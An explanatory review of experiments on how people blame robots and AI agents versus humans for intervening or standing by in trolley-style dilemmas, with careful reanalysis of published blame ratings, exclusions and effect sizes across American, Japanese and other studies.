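# How people judge robots and AI agents that intervene or stand by

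## What do these experiments ask people to judge?

The moral psychology of artificial agents is a branch of experimental psychology that studies how ordinary people judge the decisions of robots and AI systems. Researchers typically give people a vignette, a short story in which an artificial agent (a robot or AI system described as making its own decision) either intervenes in an emergency or lets events run their course. They then ask what the agent was allowed to do and how much blame it deserves. Other people read the same story about a human. The best-known result is that readers tend to blame a robot somewhat more than a human for standing by.

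Much of the work comes from a group around Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University. They adapted the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Calling a machine an "agent" here implies little about its philosophical status. In a review of the field, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) call machines moral agents only to organise the findings and take no position on whether a machine can really be one.

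### The mine train

A repairman is inspecting the rail control system of a coal mine. At one of the switches, he notices a train with four miners aboard that has lost its brakes and steering. If it continues, it will crash into a wall and kill all four. He could send it onto a long side rail, where it would slow down and the four would live. But the train would strike and kill a single miner who is working on that rail, wearing a headset to block the noise of a power tool.

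Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, gave this version of the story to some of their participants. Others read the same text with "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in place of the repairman. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, explain that the story is set in a mine because the scene is easier to picture than the usual trolley story, and because a repair robot can take over a repairman's job there without any other change to the plot.

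Researchers rely on written stories because they lack good alternatives. Malle and Scheutz point out in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that one can stage a live encounter to study a minor offence such as cheating, but not a decision about who dies. Also, nobody knows exactly what properties the robots that might one day make such decisions will have. Participants therefore have to imagine the robot they judge, and they may read the story carelessly. Malle and Scheutz tested for careless reading with two multiple-choice questions, about what the agent was doing at the start and what the train would have hit. Of their 633 participants, 3.8% got both wrong and about a quarter got one wrong.

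The story is a dilemma because the agent has a duty to save people in danger but is also forbidden to kill, so it breaks a norm whatever it does. Philosophers have used such cases to set utilitarianism (save the greater number) against Kantian ethics (never cause a person's death). Komatsu and colleagues want to know what people will accept from a machine when norms conflict, and they say they are not trying to find out which theory people prefer.

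After the dilemma, participants read that the agent either switches the train (action) or leaves it on its course (inaction). Two kinds of agent and two decisions make four versions of the story, an arrangement psychologists call a 2 x 2 design. In the standard form, each participant reads one version, chosen at random. Random assignment should spread age, temperament and attitudes to technology about evenly over the four groups. If readers of the robot version then answer differently from readers of the repairman version, by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the agent, since nothing else in the text differs.

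Scheutz and Malle asked each participant about both a human and a robot, one after the other, and the order affected the answers. Among participants who judged the human first, 14% called his inaction morally wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot's inaction. The man and his decision were the same in both cases, so the comparison itself seems to have changed people's judgments. Showing each reader only one version avoids this effect because it collects only first judgments.

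### Permissible, wrong, blameworthy

"Moral judgment" covers several questions, and much confusion in this literature comes from treating their answers as interchangeable. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology of human morality, Malle (2021) separates four classes of judgment. The simplest is an evaluation of something as good or bad. The experiments on robots mostly use the other three: norm, wrongness and blame judgments.

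A norm judgment is a judgment of what an agent may or should do. Komatsu and colleagues ask for one before the agent has decided, with a yes-or-no question about whether it is morally permissible to switch the train onto the side rail. Norm judgments concern intentional actions, and people mostly use them to guide conduct in advance. They also tend to be all-or-nothing. In a billion-word corpus of American English, Malle found that "bad" is used in phrases of degree ("pretty bad", "worse") 216 times as often as it is used categorically, while for "permissible" and similar words the ratio is between 0.2 and 1.5.

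Survey respondents do not treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent, although logically they are. Asking participants whether they would flip the switch themselves also produces different patterns of answers. Two studies of "what people think the robot should do" may therefore disagree only because their questions are worded differently.

A wrongness judgment concerns what the agent did. Scheutz and Malle first tell participants the decision and then ask whether it was morally wrong, again with only two possible answers. People reserve this verdict for intentional violations. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from the same corpus, Malle found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional. The verdict also depends on the agent's reasons, so an act can fall under a general prohibition and still not be wrong in a particular case. For example, it is wrong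 for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he does so to pull sea urchin spines out of her foot.

Participants rate blame by moving a slider from no blame at all to the most blame possible, and researchers record the position as a number from 0 to 100. According to Komatsu and colleagues, people who assign blame consider how important the broken norm was, whether the agent broke it on purpose, whether the agent could have prevented the violation, and whether its reasons were good. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, conclude from a review of the evidence that people give an agent's state of mind different weight when they judge wrongness, blame and punishment. Answers about these three judgments can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to robots.

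A reader may answer that switching the train is permissible, because four lives outweigh one, and then set the blame slider at 25 after learning that the repairman did switch it. These answers are consistent because the first is about an option open to anyone standing at that switch, while the second is about this man, who knew that someone was working on the side rail and sent a train at him. She may think that he should have looked harder for a way to warn the miner, or that anyone who deliberately causes a death carries some blame for it. People can also judge an action wrong without blaming the agent. Scheutz and Malle cite an argument by Williston that agents in moral dilemmas may act wrongly and yet not deserve blame.

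Some participants do assign blame for a decision they have just called not morally wrong. In one version of the story, hitting the single miner is what slows the train. Among readers of its human and robot forms combined, 36% of Scheutz and Malle's participants said the decision to direct the train at him was wrong, and average blame for that decision was 41.6 out of 100. If only those 36% had assigned blame, the average could not have exceeded 36, so some people who answered "not morally wrong" must have assigned blame too. Even if a study shows that people hold robots and humans to the same norms, then, people may still blame them unequally.

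### Harm done and harm allowed

People tend to judge a person who causes harm by acting more harshly than one who allows equal harm by not acting, a tendency called omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, puts the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average). This estimate is considerably uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, and tests for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) gave mixed results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions.

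The usual explanation is that somebody who brings about harm by acting seems to have caused it more than somebody who fails to prevent it, and people blame those they see as causes. Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, designed a task around this idea. Their participants rated the choices of fictional deciders who could earn more money if a stranger received more painful electric shocks. Every trial had a default outcome, and the decider could press a key to change it or do nothing. The researchers matched the trials so that pressing the key in one led to the same amounts of pain and profit as doing nothing in another. Ratings of blame and praise still depended on whether the decider had pressed the key.

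In the mine, a repairman who flips the switch has plainly caused a death, but if he leaves it alone, one can say that the broken brakes killed the four. Omission bias doesn't fit this case exactly, because the harms are unequal. The larger number of deaths counts against standing by, while causing a death counts against acting. How these balance depends on the details of the story.

The causal account applies to any kind of agent, though. A robot that flips the switch causes the miner's death just as a man would. If causation were all that mattered, the gap between blame for acting and blame for standing by should be about the same for both. The 2 x 2 design can test this. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz call the interaction between agent and decision the critical test in *AI in the Sky*, a set of studies about a drone strike. If people blame both agents more for one decision, that may only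 reflect how attractive the other decision looks in the story.

An interaction effect is a difference between differences. In Komatsu and colleagues' first experiment, with Japanese participants, average blame for the human was 38.3 when he acted and 22.0 when he did not, a difference of about 16 points. Average blame for the robot was 36.3 when it acted and 30.4 when it did not, a difference of about 6 points. The interaction is the difference between those two differences, about 10 points. A standardised effect size, d, expresses a difference in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales. The robot received 8.4 points more blame than the human for not acting, and the ratings had standard deviations of 31.7 and 24.7, which gives a d of 0.30.

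Siegel and colleagues count a d of 0.5 as moderate. At 0.30, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. If the ratings followed bell curves, then about 58 times in 100, a randomly chosen person who read about the robot's inaction would give more blame than one who read about the human's. If there were no difference, it would be 50 times in 100.

### Readers who refuse to blame a machine

Bonnefon and colleagues write that people seem to blame machines, even though this may look bizarre from a rational point of view because anger and punishment mean nothing to a machine. However, a minority of participants, about a third in many of the American studies, will not accept a robot as a proper target of moral judgment. Researchers call this refusal moral disqualification.

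Doubts about a robot's capacities come up more often with blame than with norms, most likely because blame requires readers to assume more about the robot. A reader can say what a robot may do by supposing only that it can follow rules, but to blame it for a deliberate choice, she has to suppose that it can weigh conflicting reasons and decide for itself. Komatsu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that robots did not yet have all the capacities that blame presupposes, so the vignettes describe an advanced machine and leave readers to accept or reject the premise.

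A rating of zero on the blame slider might mean that a participant thinks the robot did the right thing, or that they think it makes no sense to blame a robot. Researchers therefore ask participants to explain each answer in their own words. Malle and colleagues automatically searched these explanations for phrases such as "merely programmed", "it's a machine" and "doesn't have a moral compass". Human judges then read a subset, added cases that the search had missed and removed ones that it had misclassified. Two coders working separately agreed on 93% of cases. Komatsu and colleagues also count participants who shift the blame from the robot to its designers.

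Researchers usually drop these participants before computing averages. Malle and colleagues defend this by noting that most of these participants gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would lower the machine's average for both decisions and leave the comparison between the decisions intact. That is roughly right for the interaction (whether the gap in blame between the two decisions differs for machines and humans), provided the machine's gap is small. It does not hold for the more direct question of whether people blame a robot's inaction more than a human's.

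To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a hundred people read about the robot that stands by. Seventy accept the premise and give the robot 30 points of blame on average, while thirty refuse and leave the slider at zero, so the average across all hundred is 21. If readers of the human version give the man an average of 24, the robot gets less blame than the man overall, even though it gets more from the readers who accept the premise.

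The exclusion also makes the groups less comparable, despite random assignment, because it removes people only from the robot groups. Readers are excluded for writing that a robot is merely programmed, which nobody writes about a human repairman. The remaining readers in the robot groups are willing to take a robot seriously as a decision-maker, and they may differ in other ways from the unfiltered readers of the human version, for instance in how readily they blame anyone. Dropping the sceptics is still defensible, because a rating of zero doesn't measure blame if it means that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to blame. But the resulting averages describe only people who accept that a robot can be blameworthy, a narrower group than the public.

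## Do people blame a robot more than a human for standing by?

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported what they describe as the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. From two online experiments, with 157 and 159 participants, they concluded that people expect a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blame a robot more than a human for declining to do so. Later studies have supported the finding about blame better than the one about expectations, though they suggest the difference in blame is smaller than first reported.

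### The first experiments

In the second experiment, participants blamed the robot more than the human for standing by, with an average of 29.2 points of blame for the robot and 11.7 for the human. They blamed the robot less for sacrificing the one person, with 39.7 points for the robot and 59.9 for the human. The human therefore received 48.2 more points for the sacrifice than for standing by, while the robot received 10.5 more. The difference between these two gaps, called the interaction, is 37.7 points.

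The interaction of 37.7 points is also the sum of two differences between the agents. The robot received 17.5 points more than the human for standing by (29.2 − 11.7) and 20.2 points less for acting (59.9 − 39.7). The interaction alone doesn't show how much each decision contributed. It could be large even if people judged the two agents alike for standing by, as long as they judged the robot less harshly for acting. In this experiment, a little more than half of the interaction came from the less harsh judgment of the robot for acting.

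Of the participants who read about the human, 49% called his intervention morally wrong and 15% called his inaction wrong. The pattern reversed for the robot, with 13% calling its intervention wrong and 30% calling its inaction wrong. But in the same experiment the robot, like the human, got more blame for acting than for standing by.

The samples were small. If the four groups were about equal, each had some 40 readers. Blame ratings in later studies have a standard deviation of around 30 points. If the spread was similar here, the 95% confidence interval around the 17.5-point difference for inaction would run from about 4 to about 31 points. A study of this size can detect that people treat the robot differently, but it can't estimate the size of the difference precisely.

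The evidence that people *expect* more sacrifice from a robot was weak from the start. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the first experiment and found that 73.5% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to intervene, compared with 65.4% for the human. If people drew no distinction between the two, a difference at least that large would still appear about 36% of the time (p = .36). According to the same paper, Scheutz and Malle later repeated the study with American participants and found no detectable difference between the norms for humans and those for robots.

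### What robot did the readers have in mind?

The 2015 experiments described the robot only as "an advanced state-of-the-art robot". Malle and Scheutz worried that one reader might picture something like the benign R2-D2 of *Star Wars* and another might picture HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In three studies published in 2016, they illustrated the mine story with drawings of a human repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot and a stationary machine that the text called an AI. The text for the two robots was identical, so any difference in how readers judged them had to come from the drawings.

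In the first study, with 633 participants, readers gave the mechanical robot 31.4 points of blame for leaving the train on its course and 24.0 for switching it. They gave the human 27.8 and 47.9 for the same choices. The 27.5-point interaction was statistically significant (p = .014), but it disappeared when the text said that the agent directed the train "toward the single miner". Readers who saw the humanoid robot followed the human pattern and blamed it 10.3 points less for inaction than for action. Malle and Scheutz concluded, tentatively, that people find sacrificing the miner more acceptable in a robot than in a human only if the robot looks like a machine.

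The data are too weak to support this conclusion. There was a clear pattern for one drawing but not for the other, and that difference may be due to chance. A direct comparison of the two robots gave a p of .11, which is above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

The second study, the largest of the three with 941 people, did not reproduce the result. Participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for standing by, including the mechanical robot. The gap was 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. This 4.7-point difference was in the expected direction but well within what chance could produce. Malle and Scheutz call this a failure to replicate and published it in detail for transparency.

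The third study, with 423 participants, used a different story, in which the agent can open a chute to drop a heavy cart onto the tracks and slow the train. Participants who read only the text gave the human 53.0 points for opening the chute and 22.3 for leaving it shut, but gave the robot 26.4 for either decision. Those who also saw a drawing gave the human 49.9 points for opening it and 32.2 for leaving it shut, and gave the mechanical robot 33.6 for opening it and 38.7 for leaving it shut.

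Malle and Scheutz count this as a successful replication, but the statistics are borderline. They report p = .031 for the text-only groups, which matches a one-sided test (one that counts only differences in the predicted direction). The usual two-sided test gives about .06 for the same data. For the groups with drawings, they report p = .08. None of the three studies reproduced the wrongness reversal of 2015. By then the laboratory usually found no such effect, or only a weak one.

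Readers treated the "AI" more like the human than like the mechanical robot. They were also more likely to reject it as a target of blame. In the third study, 45% of those who saw a drawing of the AI did so, compared with 26% for the two robots. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no mental picture of an "AI" and fall back on a general sense of what would be right. If so, findings about a robot at a railway switch may not apply to software without a body, which is the kind of AI most people now encounter. But Malle and Scheutz wrote this in 2016, and people may have formed a mental picture of AI since then.

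The same participants also rated how much they would trust each agent, how comfortable they would be relying on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it seemed and how well its co-workers would like it. In the first study they rated agents that intervened higher than agents that stood by, even when the agent was the human, whom they blamed more for intervening. Someone can blame the repairman for the miner's death and still think better of him as a colleague for having acted, so blame ratings alone don't reliably show which machine people would rather have around.

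### Testing the result in Japan

In 2016 Takanori Komatsu of Meiji University published *Japanese students apply same moral norms to humans and robot agents*, a study that used a translated version of the mine story. He did not find the American pattern of blame. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that neither the kind of agent nor its decision affected whether participants called the decision wrong. Komatsu later worked with Malle and Scheutz on a more careful comparison. He and his colleagues write that differences in method make the 2016 study hard to compare with the American ones.

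Before the new experiments, they made a separate prediction for each kind of judgment. They expected fewer Japanese than American participants to refuse to judge a robot, because people in Japan are said to see robots as helpers similar to humans. They also expected norms to differ between the countries. Earlier research had found Japanese respondents somewhat more reluctant to sacrifice one person for many, and had attributed this to social relationships that change little over a lifetime, which make sacrificing somebody more serious. Because a robot has no such relationships, they expected Japanese participants to give it more licence than a human to make the sacrifice. But they expected blame to follow the American pattern, because it depends on how people reason about causes and intentions, which varies less across cultures.

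The first experiment used the switch story with 503 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing service. About 16% of those who read about the robot refused to judge it morally, half the 32% in the American studies of 2016. More participants found it permissible for the robot to switch the train (64.7%) than for the human (54.8%). Participants blamed the robot 8.4 points more than the human for inaction, a statistically significant difference. The interaction between agent (robot or human) and decision (switching or not) just missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = .06).

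The interaction is about 10 points, larger than the 8.4-point difference in inaction, yet its d is smaller (0.18 compared with 0.30). This seems to be because the d for the interaction is based on half the difference between the gaps, divided by the standard deviation, which roughly matches the reported values. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average interaction of d = 0.25 from a series by Scheutz and Malle with over 3,000 American participants. If that d was calculated the same way and the standard deviation was 30 points, the interaction would be about 15 points.

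The first experiment had no American participants, so it compared the countries only indirectly. In the second, 811 Japanese students and 518 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the same story. It was the chute story, except that a miner working behind the cart falls through with it. Komatsu and colleagues chose it as a harder dilemma because most people favour intervening in the switch story.

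About 19% of Japanese participants and 25% of American participants refused to judge the robot. Nearly all of the gap between the countries came from the blame question. When explaining what the agent was permitted to do, 4.6% of participants in each country objected that a robot is not a proper target of moral judgment. The results also matched the prediction about norms. Americans found opening the chute about equally permissible for the robot (54.8%) and the human (56.8%), while Japanese participants found it permissible more often for the robot (50.6%) than for the human (39.7%).

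With the refusers left out and the two countries averaged, participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute (42.4 and 41.2) but blamed the robot more for leaving it shut (23.7 and 14.3, d = 0.36). This interaction was significant (p = .02), and Komatsu and colleagues found no sign that it differed between the countries.

The American sample alone, however, did not show a significant difference in blame for inaction (d = 0.24, against 0.42 in Japan). This counts somewhat against a finding that American studies had established, but a sample of this size can be expected to miss a real effect now and then. With roughly a hundred American readers in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.5, so the result is compatible both with no effect in the United States and with an effect as large as the Japanese one.

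Komatsu and colleagues looked for support in other data and found a d of 0.43 for the chute story in the American data of 2016, and 0.42 in an unpublished study of 266 people. They also reanalysed data from the participants in their own experiment who had first said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it shut. In this group, participants in both countries blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human (d = 0.53).

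They argue that the reanalysis is the most meaningful test, because these participants regard inaction as a violation of a norm. But the participants had only said that the agent *may* open the chute, and they could also think it may leave the chute shut. The selection also causes a problem in the Japanese sample, where more readers gave permission to the robot than to the human, so the group that accepted the human's intervention is smaller and probably made up of somewhat different people. Permission hardly depended on the agent in the American sample, so the d of 0.51 that remained within this group is more persuasive.

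In the second experiment, participants who had read about a robot chose which of six pictures was closest to what they had imagined. Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did, but the choice had no connection with how much participants blamed the robot. If a mechanical look produced the difference, people who imagined a mechanical robot might be expected to blame it differently. The lack of a connection is only weak evidence against the 2016 result, because people may not accurately recall what they imagined, and looking at a drawing throughout a story may affect them more than imagining a robot themselves.

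### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Papers in this field sum up the finding in two ways. The first is that people blame a robot more than a human for standing by, and the second is that people blame a robot more for standing by than for acting. Either can be true without the other, because the first compares a robot with a human who made the same decision, while the second compares two decisions by a robot.

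In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Malle and colleagues claimed only a difference between the robot and the human. A year later, Malle and Scheutz described the earlier finding as "people blame robots more for inaction than action in a moral dilemma". But in the second 2015 experiment, the robot received more blame on average for acting (39.7 points) than for standing by (29.2). The wrongness judgments do fit the later description, but participants were asked about wrongness separately from blame.

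The table lists the published average blame ratings on the 100-point scale, with the two differences and the interaction calculated from them. The 2016 rows use the neutral wording and the mechanical robot, or the robot without a drawing.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human stands by | Robot acts | Robot stands by | Standing by: robot minus human | Robot: standing by minus acting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
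| 2015, Experiment 2 | 59.9 | 11.7 | 39.7 | 29.2 | +17.5 | −10.5 | 37.7 |
| 2016, Experiment 1 | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 | +3.6 | +7.4 | 27.5 |
| 2016, Experiment 3, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | +4.1 | 0 | 30.7 |
| 2016, Experiment 3, with drawing | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 | +6.5 | +5.1 | 22.8 |
| 2021, Experiment 1 (Japan) | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 | +8.4 | −5.9 | 10.4 |
| 2021, Experiment 2 (both countries) | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 | +9.4 | −18.7 | 8.2 |

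The robot gets more blame than the human for standing by in every row. It gets more blame for standing by than for acting in only two rows, both from 2016, and chance could easily produce differences of that size in groups of 30 or 40 people. In the failed replication of 2016, the robot got 13.4 points more blame for acting than for standing by. So the series supports the claim that people blame robots more than humans for inaction, but not the claim that they blame robots more for inaction than for action.

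This is unsurprising, because how much people blame acting and standing by depends heavily on the story. In the chute story of 2021, people gave an agent, robot or human, an average of 41.8 points of blame for intervening and 18.8 for refraining, perhaps because dropping a man through a chute is more graphic than throwing a switch. A robot's inaction would have to attract a lot of extra blame to overcome a difference like that. Comparing a robot and a human who both left the chute shut largely cancels out the story's influence, because the story is the same for both.

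In the table's rows for 2015 and 2016, most of the interaction comes from people blaming the robot less than the human for acting. In 2021, nearly all of it comes from people blaming the robot more for standing by. The early averages seem to conflict with Komatsu and colleagues' statement that in the large American series, blame for humans and robots differed only for inaction.

The 2016 and 2021 results differ at least partly because the 2016 averages include readers who refuse to blame a machine, while the 2021 averages leave them out. In the first 2016 study, 56 readers, a little over a third of those who judged the mechanical robot, rejected it as a target of blame, often by setting the slider to zero. If all of them had set it to zero, and they made up the same share of readers for both decisions, the remaining readers would have given the robot about 37 points of blame for acting and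 49 for standing by. That is about 11 points less than the human received for acting and 21 points more for standing by. Leaving these readers out would hardly change the interaction, but most of it would then come from inaction.

Putting the refusers back into the 2021 data, and assuming they all gave zero blame, would shrink the difference between robot and human but not remove it. The robot's average for standing by would fall from 30.4 to about 25 in the first experiment, compared with 22.0 for the human, and from 23.7 to about 19 in the second, compared with 14.3. That leaves a difference of around 4 points in both, close to the 4 to 7 points in the 2016 data. A fair estimate is that people in general blame a robot a few points more than a human for standing by, and that people who accept that a robot can be blamed blame it about 9 points more.

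The difference is small, a few points on a 100-point scale, and several of the individual differences would not be convincing alone. The same small group of researchers also produced every row in the table. The main reason to believe the difference is real is that it is in the same direction in six sets of readers, across two stories and two countries.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) gives some support from a different set-up, in which a human or a robot only recommends what to do in a moral dilemma. People blamed robots more than humans for recommending inaction, with average ratings of 5.3 and 3.4 and a standard deviation of about 3. The Bayes factor was about 70, meaning that the data are about 70 times more probable if there is a difference than if there is none, which is very strong evidence. For recommending action, the averages were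 4.2 for robots and 3.3 for humans, but the Bayes factor of 0.7 is too close to 1 to show whether people blamed them differently.

In the advice study, robots got more blame for advising inaction than for advising action (5.3 against 4.2). But the Bayes factor was only 1.35, so the data are almost as probable if people make no distinction. This result is more favourable to the claim than most of the mine studies, but it falls well short of establishing it.

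A robot in a dilemma does not avoid blame by intervening. In the 2021 chute story, readers gave 42.4 points of blame to the robot that caused a man's death and 23.7 to the robot that let four men die.

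## When does the difference shrink, vanish or reverse?

Most of the evidence that people blame a robot more than a person for standing by comes from one group's stories about a mine, in which the single death is a by-product of saving the others. Other experiments changed the story, the kind of machine or its role, and several found no extra blame for the machine. A study can fail to find a difference because people treat the two agents alike or because too few people took part. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, the figure from Komatsu and colleagues' first experiment, researchers would need about 175 readers of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 readers of each version, which is typical of the experiments that changed the story, the chance is about one in three. The size and direction of a difference therefore matter more here than whether it was statistically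 significant.

### When the death is the means

In the usual mine story, the side rail slows the train whether or not anyone is working there, so the miner's death is a side effect. Scheutz and Malle changed the story so that the train slows only because it hits the miner, which makes the death a means to an end. People generally find this kind of killing less acceptable, and Scheutz and Malle wanted to know whether people would still judge a robot more leniently than a human for it.

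In one study, 199 participants gave an average of 21.5 points of blame for leaving a train on its course, about half the 41.6 they gave for directing it at a miner, with no detectable difference between a robot and a man making the decision. Similarly, 16% called the inaction wrong, less than half the share who called the action wrong, whether the robot or the man had decided.

The means-end structure may not be the reason, because the text changed in other ways too. The agent now directs the train "toward the single miner", the phrase that removed the difference between robot and human in Malle and Scheutz's first study of 2016. The new text also mentions twice that the four can be saved or would survive, and Scheutz and Malle point out that mentioning lives saved rather than lives lost may affect judgments. The new structure also didn't make readers harsher overall. In 2015, readers gave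 the robot about 40 points and the human about 60 for causing the death as a side effect, so 41.6 is not high for a killing that uses the man as a brake.

The study was also too small to rule out a modest difference. Each version had only about 50 readers, and their ratings varied widely, so the study could estimate the gap between ratings of the robot's inaction and the man's only to within about 13 points either way. A gap of 4 or 9 points, as the other mine studies suggest, is consistent with the data. Scheutz and Malle also kept everyone in the analysis, including any readers who thought it senseless to blame a robot.

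This text is an early draft of a chapter published in 2021, by which time the same laboratory had much more data. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, by Starr, Malle and Williams, cites the published chapter for the opposite conclusion, that people consistently blame a robot more than a human for inaction and often blame the two similarly for action.

*Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2016) is a better test of structure because it varies both the dilemma's structure and the agent in the same experiment. A runaway trolley in a metal plant is heading for five workers. In the means-end version, the agent can release the safety belt of a worker hanging above the rails, and his body will stop the trolley. In the side-effect version, the agent can drop a heavy container onto the rails,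 and a worker standing on the container will die.

Of the 328 participants, 83% said that the agent should act in the side-effect version and 62% in the means-end version. On a scale from 1 to 7, they blamed standing by more than acting in the side-effect version (3.2 against 2.6), and about equally in the means-end version (2.8 against 3.1). Hristova and Grinberg had expected judgments of artificial and human agents to differ more when the death was a means, but they report no such effect. So there is good evidence that structure changes how people judge acting and standing by in general, but hardly any that it changes how they compare machines with humans.

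### A robot that feels, and a system that doesn't

The same experiment did find an unexpected difference between agents. Some participants read about a man called Cyril. Others read about Keido, a humanoid robot in the year 2050 that looks, thinks and feels like a human but is made of inorganic materials, or about MARK21, an automated system that runs the plant and makes its own decisions. Averaged over both decisions, participants gave the humanoid robot 2.5 points of blame, the man 3.1 and the automated system 3.2. The difference between the humanoid robot and the man just missed significance (p = .058).

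In *Should Robots Kill?*, Hristova and Grinberg had already published the average blame ratings for acting, which were 2.4 for the humanoid, 3.1 for the man and 3.0 for the automated system. The 2016 paper reuses these data, so the two papers count as one experiment. If the groups were similar in size, the two sets of averages imply that blame for standing by was roughly 2.6 for the humanoid, 3.1 for the man and 3.4 for the system. The usual difference is then reversed for the humanoid, which has feelings, while the system, which has none, gets slightly more blame than the man, as in the mine studies. The groups were small and the averages are rounded, so this contrast is only tentative.

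Hristova and Grinberg suggest that people see less moral agency in the humanoid than in the man, despite the description. They asked 32 students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how responsible each agent was for its actions. The averages were 5.9 for the man, 3.6 for the humanoid and 3.3 for the system. This could explain why readers blame the humanoid less than the man. But readers blame the system as much as the man, even though they think it is less responsible than the humanoid. Hristova and Grinberg propose that readers shift responsibility from the system to its designers. That should lower the system's blame score, unless readers used the system's rating to blame its designers.

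Ratings of how *right* the decision was look more like the American results. Readers rated acting well above standing by for the humanoid (4.6 against 3.4) and the system (4.9 against 3.3), but the difference for the man was about half a point and not significant. (The 2016 paper gives the man 3.7 for acting and 4.2 for standing by, but these figures must be swapped, since the overall averages don't otherwise add up and the earlier paper has 4.2 for acting.) People may therefore care more about a machine making the right choice without blaming it more for making the wrong one.

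A robot's appearance could matter as well as its inner life. The "uncanny valley" is the unease people feel at machines that look almost human. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, tested whether this unease affects moral judgment. In a public library in Espoo, Finland, 150 people read three dilemmas beside a picture of the agent: a man, Honda's obviously mechanical robot Asimo, a film android, or an even creepier blend of that android with a human face. They rated the two nearly human robots' decisions as less moral than the same decisions by the man or Asimo (p = .02), whether or not the agent had sacrificed someone.

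*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) repeated the test with 624 people, full-body photographs and a longer set of dilemmas. This time the effect depended on the decision. Creepy robots got less approval than the man and the more pleasant-looking robots for sacrificing someone, and more approval for refusing to. The greater approval for refusing goes against the usual finding. The effect did not appear in a follow-up study that showed only a symbolic image of the agent's face.

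These results concern how moral a decision seemed rather than how much blame it drew, and the effects are small. In the 2023 study, the choice between sacrificing and refusing affected ratings far more than the agent's looks did. The two papers' findings also differ on whether a creepy robot loses approval for everything it does or only for killing. Still, the results make it unsafe to generalise from "a robot" in one story to robots in general. The 2016 mine studies with drawings suggested that a mechanical look set a robot apart from a human, whereas in Espoo people judged the mechanical robot much as they judged the man.

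Laakasuo thinks the studies may disagree because they used different dilemmas. Malle and Scheutz used a story about a switch, while the studies of creepy robots used "high-conflict" dilemmas, in which the agent typically kills someone at close quarters.

### The switch and the footbridge

In the best-known high-conflict dilemma, the agent can stop a trolley only by pushing a person off a footbridge into its path. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, compared this story with the switch story in three experiments with 625 undergraduates in total. The agent was either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program", and intervening would save five people but kill one.

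In the first experiment, 195 students read the switch story. They gave the AI 44.0 points of blame on average and the railway worker 31.6, and the agent's decision made almost no difference. The AI received about 10 points more than the worker for standing by, which is close to the figure in the 2021 mine studies, but it also received 15 points more for throwing the switch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people dislike an AI making such decisions at all. In the human-robot blame asymmetry, by contrast, the extra blame is mainly for inaction.

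The third experiment used both stories with another 236 students. In the switch story, the students gave the AI 44.4 points for either decision, but gave the man 47.7 for acting and 34.0 for standing by. This closely resembles the original American pattern. However, the interaction between agent and decision was not significant when both stories were tested together. For the switch story alone, the published figures imply a p of about .06.

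Across the two experiments combined, participants blamed the AI about 10 points more than the man for standing by in the switch story, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 17. Zhang and colleagues don't present their results this way, but the estimate is valuable because it comes from a separate group of researchers, who described a program rather than a robot. Their experiments did not consistently reproduce the other half of the asymmetry. Participants blamed the AI much more than the man for acting in one experiment and slightly less in the other.

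The extra blame for the AI's inaction disappears on the footbridge. The 194 students in the second experiment gave an average of 53.2 points of blame for pushing and 38.1 for refraining, and the kind of agent made no difference. In this experiment and the third, the AI received about 2 points less than the man for standing by. The combined 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 5, so a small difference in either direction is possible, but a 10-point difference looks unlikely.

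Zhang and colleagues explain this with a dual-process theory of moral judgment. In their account, the thought of pushing someone sets off an automatic emotional reaction, and readers then concentrate on whether the agent pushed. The switch story arouses less emotion, so readers reason more deliberately and can also consider who should be deciding. But the experiments measured neither emotion nor reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues call their interpretations speculation.

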